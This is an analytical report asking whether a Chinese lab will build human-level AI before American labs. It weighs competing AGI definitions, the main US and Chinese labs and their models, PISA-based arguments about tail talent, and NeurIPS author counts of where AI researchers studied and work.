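# Is a Chinese Lab Likely to Build Human-Level AI First? What China's Talent and Research Capacity Show

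## What does it mean to ask who will build human-level AI first?

Human-level AI is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Most people in the field call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A handful of companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and a good deal of money and policy now depends on guesses about which country will build it first. One popular guess is China, partly because it has about 1.4 billion people, students who score very well on international tests, and a large and growing number of AI researchers.

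Most of that argument is about facts, but it also leans on two words, "human-level" and "first", which people use in very different ways.

### Where is the finish line?

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that such a system must be capable across many kinds of work and must do that work without a person directing every step. It doesn't have to think like a human. By this definition, the first lab to build human-level AI would be the first whose systems could take over most paid work.

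In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) instead define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide intelligence into abilities such as induction, memory and speed, and test each one much as psychologists test people. In late 2025 they found that AI was far ahead of educated adults on some tasks but lacked many core abilities altogether. A lab's model could automate most office work and still fall short of this definition because it cannot learn from last week's experience. If closing such gaps takes a new idea, research talent arguably matters more under this definition than under OpenAI's.

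An older definition of AGI would suit China rather well. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the term in 1997 meant systems usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. A country that quickly puts AI into factories and robots might build such systems before a rival with a more capable model in a data center.

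The Decoder relayed a report that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on an extra, financial condition for AGI, that the system generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. A lab that gives its models away might never meet that condition, however good the models were. The condition no longer applies. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September 2026 that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and was more of a "mission concept".

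The definitions also differ in how soon a lab could meet them. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, as Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. If they were right, American labs have already won. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a much stricter definition, which requires a system to have all the cognitive abilities humans have. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* describes his proposed test, which very few humans would pass. It would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity.

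How strict the definition is matters more for the China question than how it is worded. A loose definition places human-level AI in the past or close to the present, when American labs lead. A strict one places it later, which gives whoever is behind more years to catch up.

In September 2026, prominent figures in the industry disagreed about whether human-level AI had already arrived. OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman told reporters "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called such declarations premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades. Neither Brockman nor Huang had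 named a definition or a threshold, and no generally accepted test exists. Astra's score on a single test could also depend on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises the more basic objection that "human" is not a fixed standard, since people differ so much in ability, schooling and the tools they have. This is true, but it weakens a claim that AGI has arrived more than it weakens a comparison between countries, because a lab that leads on nearly every kind of task will rank first by most standards. The definition at the top, nearly all the intellectual work people can do, is closer to OpenAI's than to Hassabis's. It excludes physical labor and does not require Einstein's level of ability.

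### First in the lab, first on the market, first in the history books

A lab might run AGI internally before letting outsiders use it, and the world might only later agree that it was AGI. Different labs could therefore be the first to have AGI, the first to release it, and the first to be recognized for it.

A lab can already have a more capable model than the one it is selling. Within days of launching Astra, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that OpenAI used Astra to formalize and verify it.

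A release can also be drawn out. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that Google showed its Gemini 4 Argon model to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30, 2026. Google opened it to everyone on October 13, the day *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) was published. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, a public version with strong safeguards and another for approved organizations.

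Suppose an American lab built AGI and kept it in-house for a year on safety grounds, while a Chinese lab released something comparable in the meantime. The Chinese lab would be the first to release AGI even though the American lab had built it first. The talent argument is about building, so the relevant date is when a lab builds AGI, but nearly all the evidence outsiders have is about releases. Recognition comes later still and is of little use for prediction. Brockman forecast, in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, that people would look back in a couple of years and pick roughly that moment as the arrival of AGI.

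### What goes into a model

A modern AI model is essentially a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers, first until the model predicts text and other data well, then through practice on tasks where it gets feedback. Alibaba's newest model has 2.4 trillion parameters, but it uses only 71 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word), which keeps the cost down.

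All this takes compute, the computing power that labs use to train, test and run models. It comes from specialized chips, thousands of which are housed together in data centers. Researchers also need compute to try out ideas, so a shortage slows research as well as training.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed model, customers can only send requests to the company's own service. Most leading Chinese models are open and most top American ones are closed, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Open models can still come with conditions. Moonshot AI, a Beijing lab, requires a separate agreement from any company that offers its latest model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* explains. Running a model of that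 size also takes very powerful hardware. The download includes the trained parameters but not the data or know-how used to produce them.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It lets a lab cheaply acquire abilities that another lab paid to develop. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. Brookings considers distillation only part of the reason Chinese models perform so well, since the same labs also publish real innovations. Because distillation requires an existing model to learn from, it probably helps a lab stay close behind the leader more than it helps the lab overtake it.

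### The candidates

**OpenAI**, in San Francisco, has a stated mission of building AGI, although its Charter says it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others build it. Its newest models, from November 2026, are GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as its choice for the hardest projects and Sol as its choice for everyday work.

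**Anthropic**, also in San Francisco, was founded by former OpenAI staff. It launched Claude Fable 5.2 and a restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9, 2026. In pre-launch testing, the models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

"American" is a slightly awkward label for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But Google owns it and pays for its data centers, so if DeepMind built human-level AI first, that would normally count as an American first. Gemini 4 Carbon followed Argon on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), and the faster Neon came next. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Neon ranks third overall on a widely watched index of model intelligence, behind larger and slower models.

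**DeepSeek**, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. On its website, DeepSeek (2026) describes itself as a research company focused on building "world-leading general artificial intelligence", so it states its ambition at least as plainly as OpenAI does. Its current model, V4.1-Flash, came out in September 2026, and DeepSeek (2026) updated it on October 17. The company calls it the smallest model in a new family and plans to follow it with V4.1-Pro.

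**Moonshot AI**, which makes the Kimi models, opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying developers on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. Moonshot measured the model at 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model works unaided at a computer's command line, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Both were strong rivals in October, but Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since.

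**Alibaba**, the e-commerce and cloud company, builds the Qwen models, which are among the most widely downloaded open-weight models. It released its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, on November 16, 2026, without open weights, a break with earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Smaller Qwen4 models will still be open, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. Alibaba also helps make AI chips, which few AI labs do.

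**ByteDance** owns TikTok and runs the chatbot Doubao. Much of its visible effort goes into products. For example, it worked with the phone maker ZTE to launch a smartphone whose Doubao assistant can operate apps by itself.

**Zhipu**, which goes by Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It makes the GLM series of models and has released many of them with open weights.

### From many people to being first

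The talent argument has four steps. China has a great many people, so it has many highly skilled people. As a result, many top AI researchers work in China. Chinese labs therefore build frontier models, meaning models among the most capable at the time, and so one of those labs reaches human-level AI first.

An argument that depends on four inferences in a row is weaker than it feels. If each inference had a made-up 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Even if one failed, a Chinese lab could still come first for reasons that have little to do with numbers of people, such as American labs slowing down.

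Frontier research draws on people with exceptional ability and training, and a country's population or average test score is only a proxy for how many such people it has. American labs also recruit from the whole world, including China, so comparing China's 1.4 billion people with America's roughly 340 million overstates the difference in the pools the labs can hire from.

**From skilled people to researchers who work in China.** Gifted people go into other fields, or they leave. Counts of "Chinese AI talent" are often hard to read at this point, because the phrase covers people in quite different positions:

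- A researcher *from* China grew up or studied there and may now work anywhere.
- A researcher *in* China works there, possibly for a foreign employer. Microsoft has run a research lab in Beijing since the 1990s.
- A researcher *at a Chinese lab* works for DeepSeek, say, or for ByteDance, which also employs people abroad.

If a team of Chinese-born researchers at OpenAI built AGI in California, that would count as an American lab building it first. Their schooling would be evidence of how good Chinese education is, but their success would count against the prediction that a Chinese lab will be first.

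Researchers need compute to build frontier models. In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that a model's quality depends mainly on the compute used to train it, because clever methods spread quickly between the two countries. He put the American compute advantage at about tenfold at the time and estimated that this was worth one to two years. Brookings gives more credit to ingenuity, reporting that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute. Alexander looked at earlier Chinese models and saw no strong evidence that they were more efficient. If he is right, extra researchers add little until China gets more chips, and most of the argument that its talent will put it ahead fails.

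A lab can stay near the front for years without ever leading. Alexander describes Chinese strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting a manageable lag in models while catching up on chips, and trying to win on applications such as robots and factories. Brookings similarly describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency and adoption and talking much less about AGI than American ones do. It names two exceptions, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. Two may be enough, because only one lab has to succeed for China to be first.

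## Do China's population and school test scores imply more top researchers?

The case that a Chinese lab will get there first often starts from school statistics. Frontier AI research seems to depend on a small number of exceptionally able people, and a modest difference between two countries' average test scores can mean a very large difference in the share of people who score far above average. China also has four times the population of the United States, so it seems to have dozens of times as many potential top researchers.

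### The arithmetic of the tail

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average. About 1 person in 44 scores more than two SDs above the average, 1 in 740 more than three, and 1 in 31,600 more than four.

For a group with average μ and standard deviation σ, the share of people above some mark T is

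share above T = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z SDs. The curve thins out faster and faster toward the end, so a small shift in the average matters much more there than in the middle. Take a group whose average is half an SD higher than everyone else's. About 69% of its members beat the general average, compared with 50% of other people, which is a noticeable but unspectacular difference. At the four-SD mark, though, its members have only 3.5 SDs to go. About 1 in 4,300 gets there, seven times the usual share.

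The physicist Steve Hsu applied this to China in the late 2000s. He used results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the 2006 mathematics test, pupils in Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan averaged 548 points. The OECD average was about 500, with an SD of about 90, so the gap was roughly half an SD. If China's 1.3 billion people had the same advantage, about 300,000 of them would be above the four-SD mark (1.3 billion ÷ 4,300). The United States, with about 300 million people at the OECD average, would have about 10,000. China's total would be thirty times larger because it has a little over four times as many people and its higher average would make people above that mark seven times as common.

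Hsu warned that the normal curve might not hold so far from the average. He also assumed that mainland China, which had not taken the 2006 test, would come to match Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan as living standards and schooling improved. He estimated that no more than 200 to 300 million people on the mainland had a middle-class life at the time.

The four-SD mark came from Lawrence Summers, then president of Harvard, who suggested in 2005 that physicists at leading research universities were three and a half to four SDs above average. He was giving an impression and had no test scores for physicists.

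### China's scores in PISA 2025

In mainland China, the latest PISA results, from September 2026, cover only Beijing, Shanghai and two coastal provinces, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part (Schleicher, 2026, *PISA 2025*). The average scores below come from OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. Most of the shares of top performers, meaning students at PISA's two highest proficiency levels, come from 欧 (2026), *透视PISA中国成绩单*, a front-page article in China Education Daily.

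| Subject | Four Chinese jurisdictions | United States | OECD average | Top performers, four Chinese jurisdictions | Top performers, OECD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 612 | 463 | 463 | 54% | 8% |
| Science | 597 | 502 | 482 | 36% | 7% |
| Reading | 527 | 490 | 461 | 10% | 6% |
| Computational problem solving | 560 | 513 | 500 | – | 26% |

In mathematics, the four Chinese jurisdictions scored 49 points higher than Singapore, which came second with 563. Their average student would be a top performer elsewhere.

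The four jurisdictions' lead over the United States is much smaller in computational problem solving, a new test that is probably the closest to what AI researchers do. Students had to build and debug simple programs, run experiments on computer models and learn from feedback as they went. The four jurisdictions came third, behind Macao and Singapore, and scored 47 points above the United States, compared with 149 points above it in mathematics. The OECD also found that the Chinese students did worse on the new test than students around the world with similar science scores. Finland was the only other system with this result among those that scored above the OECD average on the test.

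The American figures need some caution because too few schools gave complete responses. Chalkbeat (2026) quotes the OECD's warning that it could not rule out bias or determine its most likely direction, so American students might be better or worse than their scores suggest. Still, the bias would have to be huge to account for a gap of 149 points.

The OECD advises against converting score gaps like this one into years of school. Students of about 15 gain roughly 20 points a year, so the conversion would put the Chinese students more than seven years ahead of the Americans, which is absurd at that age. The yearly gain also varies a lot between countries. Schleicher gives it as 27 points in mathematics in England and 13.5 in the United States.

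A fairer way to use these results is to count the top performers directly, without a bell curve. The four jurisdictions had about 196 million residents in the 2020 census, compared with roughly 340 million people in the United States. If 8% of American students are top performers in mathematics, like the OECD average, and 15-year-olds make up the same share of the population in both places, these four jurisdictions alone have almost four times as many top performers as the whole United States. They have fewer children per resident than America does, which lowers the ratio but probably leaves it well above one. This count also leaves out top performers in the rest of China.

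This is better evidence for a large Chinese talent pool than Hsu's calculation, because the students actually took the test. But one in twelve OECD students is a top performer in mathematics, and frontier labs are far more selective than that.

### The old formula with the new scores

Hsu's method gives a strange answer when applied to the 2025 scores. If the SD stays at 90, the four-SD mark is 463 + 4 × 90 = 823 points. That is only 2.34 SDs above the average for a group that averages 612, so about 1 person in 105 in that group would pass it. If all of China scored like the four jurisdictions, more than 13 million Chinese people would count as having the ability that was supposed to distinguish a physics professor at a top university.

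China does not have 13 million potential physics professors of that caliber. The mark no longer picks out rare ability. It could stand in for something like "able to do first-rate research" only if mathematics scores and research ability rise together. A school system can raise its students' scores by an SD or more through good teaching and a lot of practice without making first-rate researchers a hundred times as common.

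The estimate also changes a lot with assumptions that nobody can check. The table keeps the mark at 823 points and varies only the average and the SD.

| Assumed Chinese average | Assumed SD | Share above 823 points | Number in a population of 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 463 (OECD average) | 90 | 1 in 31,600 | 44,000 |
| 508 (half an SD higher) | 80 | 1 in 24,300 | 58,000 |
| 508 | 90 | 1 in 4,300 | 330,000 |
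| 508 | 100 | 1 in 1,220 | 1.1 million |
| 612 | 80 | 1 in 240 | 5.8 million |
| 612 | 90 | 1 in 105 | 13 million |

The largest number is about 300 times the smallest. Even with the average fixed at 508, raising the standard deviation from 80 to 100 multiplies the result by 20.

Moving the mark also changes the comparison between the countries. With a half-SD advantage and today's populations, China would have about 19 times as many people as the United States above three SDs, 30 times as many above four, and 49 times as many above five. Nobody knows which mark is right for AI research, or whether there is one. Persistence, taste in problems and skill at working in a team presumably matter a lot too, and a mathematics test doesn't measure any of them directly.

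The science results contradict another assumption, that scores are equally spread out in both countries. The OECD gives a standard deviation below 90 for the four Chinese jurisdictions, which is unusually small for places that score so high. The United States has one of the widest spreads of any country, with more than 290 points between the 90th and 10th percentiles. If scores follow a normal curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 113.

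If science scores had a standard deviation of 100 in both places, the share of students scoring above 882, which is 400 points above the OECD average, would be about 30 times as high in the four jurisdictions as in the United States. With standard deviations of 90 in the four jurisdictions and 113 in the United States, the share would be only about twice as high (1 in 1,300 against 1 in 2,600), and the advantage would disappear at a mark of around 970. This shouldn't be read as good news for America, because a wide spread can come mostly from students who do very badly, and their scores are poor evidence that many other students do exceptionally well.

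PISA was not designed to measure people this rare. Just over 12,000 students took the test in the four jurisdictions, so the sample would contain about three people above the mark if the true rate were 1 in 4,300, and most likely none if it were 1 in 31,600. The highest proficiency level in mathematics starts at 669 points, more than 150 below the mark, and few questions are hard enough to separate a very good student from an exceptional one. Each student answers only part of the question pool, and the OECD fills in the rest with a statistical model that relies on normal curves, so the shape of the far tail comes partly from the model.

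### One-seventh of China

About a seventh of China's people live in the four jurisdictions, which are among the country's richest places. An EducationHQ article on Australia's results notes that the four are not representative of China as a whole.

The choice of provinces has made a big difference before. Shanghai took part alone in 2009 and 2012 and came first. In 2015 it took part with Beijing, Jiangsu and Guangdong, and the mainland fell to 10th in science and 6th in mathematics, according to China Daily's *Asia dominates world education rankings* (2016). In 2018 Zhejiang replaced Guangdong, and the mainland came first in every subject. Its mathematics score rose from 531 to 591. Schools rarely improve that much in three years, so most of the rise probably came from the change of provinces.

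Hsu's assumption of a half-SD advantage requires a national average of 508 points. With a seventh of the country averaging 612, the rest would have to average about 491, slightly above the United Kingdom's 488. China's other cities may be able to achieve that, but it is a lot to expect of its poorer villages.

Critics have also asked whether the test misses poor children within the places that take part. Tes' *More than a quarter of Shanghai pupils missed by international Pisa rankings* describes the dispute over Shanghai's 2012 results, in which Tom Loveless, a former teacher and Harvard professor, argued that the scores left out many children of rural migrants. Under China's household registration system (hukou), these children lacked the residency status needed to attend the city's high schools, so many had gone back to their home provinces by age 15.

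The OECD responded that Shanghai had followed the same sampling rules as everyone else. PISA covers 15-year-olds who are in school, in seventh grade or above. That response answers a charge of cheating but not Loveless's objection, because testing only enrolled students inflates the scores of any city that sends poor teenagers away.

For 2025, we can put an upper limit on how much incomplete coverage raised the scores. The OECD found that more than 75% of all 15-year-olds in the four jurisdictions reached the baseline level of proficiency, and it counted everyone outside the test's coverage as falling short, so the test must have covered at least three-quarters of them. If it missed a full quarter, and those teenagers would have averaged 463 points in mathematics, 149 fewer than the students who were covered, including them would lower the average from 612 to about 575. That would still be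 the highest in the world. The calculation leaves out teenagers who had already moved to another province and were no longer in the population count, so it doesn't fully answer Loveless's objection.

The high scores don't come only from privileged children. Fortune (2019) reported that household incomes in the same four jurisdictions were well below the OECD average in 2018, yet their most disadvantaged tenth of students read better than the average OECD student. In 2025, family background explained less than 10% of the variation in science scores there, compared with 12% across the OECD. The gap between urban and rural students remains but has narrowed since 2018, according to Xin Tao, who heads a national center for monitoring school quality (quoted in 欧).

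Conditions are worse in the countryside outside these provinces. The Stanford economist Scott Rozelle has surveyed rural Chinese children for decades, and *Invisible China* (2020), which he wrote with Natalie Hell, describes widespread anemia, intestinal worms and uncorrected poor eyesight. In several of his team's surveys, around half of the rural toddlers tested were delayed in their cognitive development. The book also reports that most of China's workforce never attended high school. Enrollment has risen a great deal since those workers were teenagers, but toddlers his team tested in 2015 will not reach university until the early 2030s.

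All this makes 1.4 billion a misleading starting point, and rural poverty wastes an enormous amount of Chinese talent. But that poverty doesn't reduce the talent in Shanghai or Hangzhou, so it affects the number of exceptional scorers less than one might think. A country where one-seventh of the people do extremely well and the rest are average has many more exceptional scorers than a single bell curve around its national average would suggest, because nearly all of them come from the high-scoring seventh.

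### Why Japan doesn't lead in AI

High test scores alone don't produce leading AI labs. Japan has few, if any, such labs, though its students had the highest scores of any OECD member in all three main subjects in 2025, according to Jiji Press (2026), *Japanese Students Earn Top Scores among OECD Countries in PISA*. Japan averaged 525 points in mathematics and South Korea 522.

By Hsu's method, with a standard deviation of 90 and the mark at 823 points, about 57,000 people in Japan would be above the mark, compared with about 11,000 in the United States. South Korea would have about 21,000, with less than a sixth of the US population. Yet neither Japan nor South Korea has a lab that competes with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for the best model, and both countries trail China in AI.

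The comparison with Japan and South Korea is limited because two countries are a small sample, and both lead in other demanding fields, such as memory chips in South Korea's case. China also has things that Japan lacks, including giant internet companies of its own and several labs already close to the leaders. Still, Japan's example shows that a country can have plenty of people who are very good at mathematics and not lead in AI, so test scores alone can't predict which country will win. It doesn't show that talent is unimportant.

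One possible explanation is that strong students lose their advantage after leaving school. The OECD checked this for literacy by comparing people who were 15 in 2009 with adults from the same birth years. In Japan, literacy was higher in adulthood at every level of performance. In South Korea, the average at around age 30 was about the same as at 15, but only because weaker readers had declined, while the strongest still did very well. So the strongest students do not seem to lose their advantage in Japan and South Korea, the two countries where the test-score argument fails most clearly. The comparison did not include China.

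Career choice is a more plausible way for China to lose potential researchers. 欧 reports that only 16.4% of students in the four Chinese jurisdictions expect to work in a science-related job, which is low by international standards. An earlier OECD brief, *What kind of careers in science do 15-year-old boys and girls expect*, put the average across member countries at almost one in four.

China's larger population partly makes up for this. About 16 million children were born in China in 2009, and about 4 million in the United States. If the 16.4% held for the whole country, some 2.6 million Chinese students of that age would expect a science-related career. At one in four, the American figure would be about a million. Teenagers' expectations are also a weak guide to the careers they end up in, especially when AI jobs pay as well as they do now.

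Students who took the recent tests are also too young to affect the present race very much. A student who was 15 in 2025 will be 25 in 2035, about the age when people finish a doctorate or start serious research. Researchers who are 35 today were 15 around the time of the 2006 test, when no part of mainland China participated. If human-level AI is built within a few years, the schools of 2006 will matter much more than those of 2025.

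### What a score can't tell us about ability

Arguments like Hsu's sometimes move from test scores to claims about inborn intelligence, which the data don't support. In 2006, Finnish students averaged 548 points in mathematics, the same as the three East Asian systems in Hsu's calculation. By 2025 their average had fallen 79 points to 469, a drop of almost 0.9 of an SD, which is far too fast for genetic change to explain. An estimate of Finland's supply of geniuses based on the 2006 score would now be many times too high.

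Test scores depend on teaching, practice, health, effort and which teenagers are still in school. A score gap between countries is evidence about what their 15-year-olds have learned, not evidence of innate differences between groups. The argument that China has a large talent pool doesn't depend on such differences.

### Olympiads and gifted classes

Supporters of the talent argument can answer much of this well by setting aside the bell curve and looking at exceptional people directly, such as the teenagers who compete in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each country sends up to six students to solve six very hard problems over two days. China placed first in six of the seven contests from 2019 to 2025, once in a tie with the United States.

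In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule found that Olympiad contestants with higher scores went on to publish more mathematics and receive more citations. But contestants from low-income countries published about a third fewer papers than equally high scorers from rich countries. Contestants' later research depended heavily on where they lived and what opportunities they had, as well as on their ability at 18.

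The Olympiad is less informative about the size of the talent pool, because a team of six could come from a country with a hundred brilliant young mathematicians or one with ten thousand. The United States won outright in 2024 and usually finishes near the top, which would be surprising if China's thirtyfold advantage were real and translated directly into results. Training also affects results, and Chinese teams prepare very intensively.

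China is also unusually good at finding gifted students early. The University of Science and Technology of China has run a special class for them since 1978, and some enter in their mid-teens. In 2005, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao set up an elite program at Tsinghua University that takes a few dozen students a year, many of them Olympiad medalists. Graduates of this "Yao Class" founded the AI company Megvii, and others have become professors at leading American universities. China tests students on a much larger scale through the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, which more than 13 million people now take each year.

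Selection on this scale makes a large population more useful. A brilliant child in a Chinese city will probably sit a competitive exam within a few years, whereas one in a country with poor schools may never be noticed. Selection also weakens the objection based on average scores, because a system that finds and trains its best few thousand students can supply its labs well even if most rural schools are bad.

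How much this helps China depends on how many such people a lab needs. A leading lab employs hundreds of researchers, or perhaps a few thousand. Even by Hsu's figures, the United States had 10,000 people above the four-SD mark, before counting immigrants. If several hundred exceptional researchers are enough to build a frontier model, both countries have had enough for years, and having thirty times as many would bring much less than thirty times the progress. A much larger pool would help more if breakthroughs come from a handful of people so rare that even the United States has only a few. A country with more candidates would then be more likely to produce the best one, though no school test can identify such people in advance.

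## Where do the top AI researchers come from, and what do the counts miss?

Several organizations have counted working AI researchers, usually by looking at who gets papers accepted at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest and most selective meetings in the field. By that measure, China overtook the United States in 2025. More NeurIPS authors now work in China than in any other country, and over half of all the conference's authors earned their first degree in China.

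A NeurIPS paper is still only a proxy for what matters here, which is the ability to build a frontier model.

### Three rounds of counting

The think tank MacroPolo began the series with the 2019 conference. Its researchers took a random sample of 175 accepted papers and used LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources to find where all 675 authors had studied and where they now worked. They counted people as coming from China if they took their undergraduate degree there, regardless of nationality. MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020) reported that 29% of these authors had first degrees from China, but only 10.6% worked at Chinese institutions, while nearly 60% worked at American ones.

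MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise for 2022 with 186 papers and 867 authors. The share of authors with a first degree from China had jumped to 47%, but more authors still worked in the United States than in any other country.

The third round is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026, after MacroPolo had closed. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 people for its 2025 conference. Ma and Yang took their data from OpenReview, the website where authors submit papers and fill in their own career histories. They used AI tools to process the profiles and had people check the results (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). They could trace 10,280 authors, about 40% of the total, from first degree to current employer. The Information's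 *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the exact shares working in each country.

The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* (2026) provides an independent check on the same conference. Its journalists applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 people, according to La Nación's Spanish version of the analysis, *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*.

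| Count | Conference | Authors studied | First degree in China | Working in China | Working in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo | 2019 | 675 | 29% | 10.6% | nearly 60% |
| Carnegie Endowment | 2022 | 3,153 | 46% | 27.1% | 46.4% |
| Carnegie Endowment | 2025 | 10,280 | 57% | 40.6% | 34.2% |
| The Economist | 2025 | almost 4,000 | 51% | 37% | 32% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. The MacroPolo figures for 2019 and The Economist's figures assign researchers to countries by their employer's nationality, while Ma and Yang use the country where the person works. A researcher at Microsoft's lab in Beijing could therefore count toward the United States in one row and China in another.

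The number of NeurIPS authors has grown since 2022, when it was 9,617, so America's share could fall without researchers leaving. If the sampled authors were typical, the number working in the United States roughly doubled in three years, from about 4,500 to 8,800, while the number in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,400.

China relies far less than America on AI researchers who took their first degree abroad. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that 97% of the tracked authors working in China took their first degree there, while 34% of those working in the United States took theirs in America. In The Economist's sample, authors at American institutions were as likely to have a Chinese first degree as an American one, at about 35% each. Google employed the most of these researchers in 2022, but Peking University and Tsinghua University now rank first and second.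 Five of the top ten employers are Chinese, up from two.

### Nowhere near thirty to one

Steve Hsu's bell-curve method implies that China should have about thirty times as many people of exceptional ability as the United States. The ratio among NeurIPS authors is much smaller, at 4.3 to 1. Ma and Yang traced 5,903 authors to a first degree in China and 1,369 to one in the United States. China's population is 4.1 times America's, so the two countries produce NeurIPS authors at almost the same rate per head.

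The ratio is also close to what one would expect from the number of science and engineering degrees each country awards. In 2020, China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in these fields and the United States about 500,000, a ratio of 3.4 to 1, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), which summarizes an article Ma wrote for The Washington Post.

This is only a rough test of Hsu's estimate, because many NeurIPS authors are well below four SDs above average, some people at that level go into finance or medicine, and some of the American degrees belong to foreign students. Still, if a huge advantage in rare ability carried over into AI research, Chinese-educated authors should outnumber American-educated ones by much more than population alone would explain.

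The ratio of authors with Chinese first degrees to those with American ones may keep rising. It was about 1.5 to 1 in 2019, when 29% of authors had a Chinese first degree and 20% an American one, and it had nearly tripled by 2025. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, which reports The Economist's results, puts the American share in 2025 at 12%, almost the same as the 13% that Ma and Yang found.

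### How solid is China's lead?

For 2022, MacroPolo put the share of authors with a Chinese first degree at 47%, while Ma and Yang give 46% for the same conference, probably because they used different samples. MacroPolo looked up 867 people. Ma and Yang seem to have recounted that year with their new method, since their 2022 figures cover 3,153.

A one-point difference is well within the margin of error, which MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives as 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of size n, the largest such margin is

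margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n) ≈ 0.98 / √n

MacroPolo's margin of error is about 7 points, which fits a sample of 186 papers. A sample of 867 authors would give about 3 points, so MacroPolo evidently treated each paper as one observation. This is the cautious choice because coauthors often work in the same place, and counting six researchers from one Tsinghua laboratory adds little more information about the world's researchers than counting one.

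The same formula gives The Economist's sample of 600 papers a margin of error of about 4 points. The magazine's figures for where people work are within 4 points of Ma and Yang's, but its 51% for Chinese first degrees is 6 points lower than their 57%. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Ma and Yang could include only authors with a complete profile, and Chinese-educated researchers may be more likely to have one.

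The missing authors could also change the main result. Among the 10,280 people Ma and Yang traced, about 660 more worked in China than in the United States. They didn't trace the other 15,400 or so. Among those, if the share working in the United States were just over 4 percentage points higher than the share working in China, the two countries would be level. The Economist's random sample doesn't have this problem, but it is too small to settle the matter alone. If each paper counts as one observation, the sample's 5-point gap between China and the United States has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points.

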